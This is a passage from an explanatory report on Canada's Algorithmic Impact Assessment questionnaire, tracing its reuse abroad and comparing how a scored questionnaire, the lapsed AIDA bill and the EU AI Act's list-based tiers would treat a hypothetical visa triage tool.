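The OECD helped foreign officials find the Canadian tool. Its public-sector innovation office, OPSI, wrote in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) that the questionnaire "can be applied elsewhere" and labelled it "Can be remixed". The OECD also lists the tool in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own description. These listings made the tool easier to reuse, but they do not show that anyone reused it, nor are they independent evidence that it works.

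Canada also tried to influence the OECD's work. In June 2021 Benoit Deshaies, then the Secretariat's director of data and AI policy, commented on a draft OECD framework for classifying AI systems. Deshaies (2021), *Comparison of the OECD's AI Systems Classification Framework*, compared the draft with the Canadian questionnaire. The draft described a system along four dimensions: context, data and input, model, and task and output. Policymakers could use the description to think about risk, but it did not assign a risk level or trigger any duties. The Canadian questionnaire covered only systems under the directive, but the answers determined which obligations applied.

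Deshaies praised the draft but thought "classification" was the wrong word, because the framework listed each system's characteristics without assigning it to a class. He proposed "characterisation" instead. The OECD kept "classification" in the title of the final framework in 2022.

His other suggestions closely resembled parts of the Canadian questionnaire. He wanted the OECD to record why an organization was automating, how easily it could explain the model's results, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. A framework without the last two items could treat a week's delay in a payment much like a permanent loss of status. His comments show what a Canadian official wanted other countries to adopt, but they do not establish that the OECD adopted it.

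### Researchers and the questionnaire format

Researchers have used the tool both as a model and as an example of the limits of questionnaires. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, the 2021 paper that cites Karlin and Corriveau for the Canadian requirement, calls the tool checklist-style, which is accurate because officials mostly choose from fixed answers.

Corriveau wanted this format to give outside researchers and civil society groups a standard way to compare which decisions the government was automating. Free-form essays from dozens of departments would be much harder to compare.

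Tessa Darbyshire, who managed responsible AI at the publisher Elsevier, defended the format in Darbyshire (2022), *In Praise of the Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment framework*. She liked that it had few free-text boxes, which gave teams less room to write that their system could do no harm. She also thought Canada had avoided the argument over what counts as AI by asking about automated decisions. One question separates software that supports a person from software that replaces their judgment, and she considered the answer a quick indication of how much human oversight remains.

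Darbyshire recommended the tool as a starting point and expected users to change it. By her account, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tested the framework with the National Health Service and added questions about how easily people could detect an AI system's effects and how it might alter relations between patients and clinicians. These additions support her claim that the format is adaptable, but they also show a weakness of using one form for every field, since a questionnaire written for all federal departments is unlikely to include the questions a doctor would ask.

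New Zealand and Uruguay moved further from the checklist by asking teams for a written report or a group discussion instead of assigning a risk level automatically. Neither government's documents describe this as a rejection of Canada's scoring. Still, of the governments with a documented link to Canada, only Mexico is known to have published a guide in which the score decided an agency's duties.

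### What other governments could copy

The questionnaire was easy to copy. Canada published the code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change it as long as they keep the license notice. The Inter-American Development Bank offers the same code to governments in its region through its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The tool already worked in English and French, so adding Spanish took little work. According to the Government of Canada's page for the tool, it stores answers only on the user's computer, so a foreign official can try it without sending Canada any information.

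The authority behind the questionnaire is much harder to copy than the questionnaire itself. In Canada, that authority belongs to the Treasury Board, and even there compliance has been uneven. A digital agency such as Agesic can publish the same questions without having the power to make a ministry answer them. An agency that adopts the four levels still needs someone with the power to withhold approval at the highest level.

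Governments that copy the code also have to maintain it themselves. The OECD's catalogue entry describes an older version with 85 questions, 21 fewer than the current one. A government that copied that version would have to find and add the changes. The white paper contrasts New Zealand's guidance, which has fallen behind, with Canada's, which officials have kept current and connected to newer advice on generative AI.

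The foreign adaptations are better evidence of the Canadian government's influence than of Karlin's. Agesic credited the Government of Canada, and the OECD and CAF traced Mexico's guide to the directive and its questionnaire. Corriveau alone signed the 2018 proposal whose five headings resemble Mexico's, and Deshaies wrote the comments to the OECD. Karlin's contribution to the features adopted abroad, such as the four levels and the scored questions, is as uncertain as his contribution to the original design.

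## How does it differ from Canada's failed AI bill and the EU AI Act?

The directive covers only the federal government's own use of software. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the Canadian government proposed in 2022, would have regulated companies and exempted federal institutions, but Parliament never passed it. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds both companies and public bodies. It classifies systems mainly by a list of uses, while the directive uses a score.

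### What AIDA would have required

AIDA was one of three statutes in Bill C-27; the other two concerned privacy. Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that AIDA surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public about it.

The Canadian bill's main duties would have applied to high-impact systems. A company would have had to work out whether its system was high-impact, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, and publish a description of the system. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to tell the industry minister as soon as feasible.

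But the bill did not define "high-impact." Cabinet was to do that later by regulation, along with deciding how companies should assess their systems and setting most details of the fines. The government called this approach agile. Scassa replied that agile regulation needs a regulator that can experiment and learn, and AIDA did not create one. She also warned that key parts of the law might never take effect. She noted that Canada's anti-spam law gave people a right to sue, but 12 years after its enactment the government had still not written the regulations that right depended on.

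In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed seven initial classes of high-impact systems. They covered AI used in:

- employment decisions
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification, or judging people's behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
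- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- police work

These classes would have made AIDA much more like the EU's law, which also starts from a list of uses.

The exemption for federal institutions remained a major gap. As Scassa read it, a company selling software to a department might have had duties while designing it, but the department would have had none. AIDA would not have covered software that a department built for itself at all. The directive would have filled much of this gap, but it also leaves out the tax agency and the armed forces. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues recommended extending AIDA to government institutions and banning some uses, including social scoring by the state.

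They also wanted an independent commissioner who answered to Parliament. Under AIDA, the minister would have enforced the law or delegated the work to a commissioner inside the minister's own department, which also promotes Canada's AI industry. The minister could have ordered an audit, but the company would have chosen and paid the auditor. AIDA included no complaint procedure for people who believed a system had harmed them.

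AIDA also defined harm more narrowly than the directive does. It covered physical or psychological harm, property damage and economic loss to individuals, whereas the directive also considers effects on communities and ecosystems. Scassa thought this difference mattered for discrimination, because bias can be easier to see across a group than to prove in one person's case.

The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when the governor general ended the parliamentary session at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. The bill lapsed with the session, and the government did not bring AIDA back.

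### Canada's position since the bill died

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon minister for AI. Solomon said he would revive the privacy part of C-27 but not its wide-ranging AI rules, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). He had also said that Canada would not regulate AI alone if the United States and China were not interested.

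The federal government's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) takes the same direction. Its chapter on protecting the public acknowledges that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, health care and public services. The strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and a certification program for trustworthy products. It does not list a general AI act among its actions.

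Privacy law can regulate some automated decisions, so companies may still face new duties. Certification is a weaker substitute for AIDA because it helps people choose products for themselves, but doesn't help people affected by software that others chose, such as someone refused a loan by a bank that uses it.

### The EU AI Act's tiers

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain ways of predicting crime. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour over time and across different settings in a way that leads to unfavourable treatment. In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

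Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, the tier below the bans. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must pass an independent check under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, employment, policing and migration. The provider, the organization that develops the system or has it developed, must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

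The Act sets transparency rules for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. For example, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated images and text so that software can detect them. Most other systems are subject to few rules, apart from a general requirement that organizations support AI literacy among their staff. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

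A use on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment
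- prepare material for an assessment

The exception never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The provider decides whether the exception applies, records its reasons before launch and registers the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

This gives providers a reason to understate what their systems do, much as Canadian departments have a reason to seek a low score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* came out in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for guidance. Under the draft, a narrow description or a disclaimer would not protect a provider if people will realistically use its system for high-risk purposes, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes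 draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI*.

Some organizations that use high-risk systems must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe who it could affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong.

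The amended Act requires the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, to prepare a questionnaire for this assessment, including an automated version. It would look rather like Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in which the answers determine a system's impact level. In the EU, however, the system is already high-risk when the assessment begins, and the answers do not change its tier.

### When the EU's rules apply

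The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through amendments known as the digital omnibus. The main reason for the delay, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The dates below come from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except for the general start date. The amendments did not change that date, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms.

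| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most rules outside the high-risk tier, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Annex III list (originally August 2026) |
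| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use |

The EU's main duties are still a year away, and many government systems have until 2030. Canada's directive covers much less, but departments have been working under it since 2019. Their record of late and uneven assessments shows how the directive works in practice, and no such record exists yet for the EU's high-risk rules.

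### The three designs compared

| | Canada's directive | AIDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a system gets its tier | Score from a questionnaire | Criteria or classes to be set after the bill | List of products and uses, with exceptions |
| Who applies the test | The department using the system | The company responsible for the system | The provider |
| Who is bound | Most federal departments | Companies trading across provincial or national borders | Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI |
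| Bans | None | None | Several |
| Who enforces | Treasury Board Secretariat | Industry minister | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |

In all three, the organization with an interest in the result makes the first judgment about its own system. They differ more in who can overrule that judgment. National authorities in the EU can demand a provider's reasons for claiming the exception, and people can complain to these authorities. For the systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines. The Treasury Board Secretariat can also impose penalties, but it belongs to the same government as the departments it oversees.

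### One visa tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a government receives more visitor visa applications than its officers can read closely. It builds a tool that learns from past cases to predict how likely each applicant is to overstay. Low-risk files go to a fast stream and the others to a full review, but an officer makes every final decision. Canada already had something similar in 2018. Barry Sookman's technology law blog quotes a University of Toronto report in which an analyst at the immigration department confirmed that software was sorting some applications into simple and complex cases.

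Canada's directive covers the tool because it assists the officer who decides. If its answers to the risk questions score 80 of 169 points, or 47 percent, it is at level II. The department must then publish its assessment, tell applicants about the tool and have at least one expert review it. Several more points could put the tool at level III, where the deputy head must approve it and a person must make the final decision, as already happens here.

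AIDA would have placed no duties on the immigration department. A company that supplied the tool might have had to assess and reduce the tool's risks, but only if the regulations classified it as high-impact. Champagne's list of high-impact classes included AI that decides who gets a service and in what order. It is debatable whether a visa counts as a service, so it is unclear whether the list would have covered the tool.

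In an EU country, the tool would be high-risk. Annex III covers both AI that assesses the risk posed by someone who wants to enter and AI that helps officials examine visa applications. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives almost the same example, a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk. The exception would not apply, because the ranking influences how closely officers examine each person and the tool profiles applicants.

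Since the government built the tool, it would have the duties of both provider and user. It would have to manage the risks, document the tool, arrange human oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights. It would also have to register the tool, but the Act keeps entries for migration systems in a non-public part of the database. Canada's rule is more open on this point, since the department must publish its assessment.

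The EU AI Act has no ban aimed specifically at migration tools, as an article on Verfassungsblog, a legal affairs site, points out. Its general ban on social scoring could still apply if such a tool rated applicants' behaviour across unrelated parts of their lives.

Small changes to the tool would alter these results. If it only checked whether applicants had attached every document, the European Commission would treat that as a narrow procedural task, so the provider would have to document and register the tool but could avoid the high-risk duties. Canada's guide on scope excludes similar checks for missing information. If officials replaced the model with a points formula they wrote themselves, Canada's directive would still apply, but the EU Act might not, because the Commission's examples don't count a simple rules engine as AI. A crude formula can sort people as unfairly as a trained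 model, so applicants would have reason to care about both.

### Scores and lists

A score can distinguish between two tools with the same general use. For example, one visa tool might speed up approvals for repeat visitors, while another selects people for a long interview. The EU list could make both high-risk with largely the same duties, whereas Canada could place them at different levels. The EU does vary some duties by provider size, such as by letting smaller companies file simpler documentation. This lowers their costs, but a small company's mistake can harm an applicant just as much as a large company's.

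The people filling in the questionnaire can see how to lower the score, which is the weakness of using one. A team whose system scores 51 percent has a reason to reconsider an answer or two, especially on questions that call for judgment. This incentive is not evidence that any department has adjusted its answers to get a lower score.

With a list, a company can usually tell before it builds anything whether the strict rules will apply, and so can a court, a journalist or a person the system affects. Under a scoring system, outsiders have to wait for the organization to publish its answers. The EU's exception reduces this advantage because borderline cases again depend on what the provider says about its own system. But the exception can't be used for systems that profile people, which excludes many of the most worrying cases.

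Lists also go out of date. The original EU Act did not specifically ban apps that turn ordinary photos of people into nude images. As these apps spread, the EU had to pass new legislation to ban them, and the ban took effect more than two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a full new law, but someone has to notice the problem first. The directive's broad definition would cover a new technique as soon as officials used it in an administrative decision. But the directive's questionnaire has a similar weakness to a list, because a danger that none of its questions covers adds nothing to the score.

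A score probably suits a government regulating its own departments, because the same authority can revise the questions and ask for a new assessment. A list makes more sense for a law that can fine thousands of companies, which need to know in advance what the law requires. Canada could also combine the two, for example by setting level III as the minimum for visa decisions and letting the score raise a particular tool to level IV. That would keep some flexibility while making it harder for a department to avoid the most important safeguards through a low score.

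### Whether the directive shaped either law

The directive influenced the wording of a Canadian privacy bill, not AIDA. Barry Sookman's blog traces the definition of "automated decision system" in the government's 2020 privacy bill to the directive. Both texts cover technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers." The bill borrowed the definition but not the directive's impact levels or scored questionnaire. It died before the 2021 election, and the government brought back a new version in Bill C-27 alongside AIDA.

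The case that the directive influenced AIDA is weaker. Scassa describes both as risk regulation, but she does not say that AIDA's drafters worked from the directive. Her comparison gives some reason to doubt that they did, since AIDA lacks the directive's attention to communities.

She puts the EU Act in the same category, along with an American framework for managing AI risks, but does not trace the Act to the directive either. Canadian and European officials could both have drawn on research into risk-based regulation, which attracted serious scholarly attention in the early 1990s.
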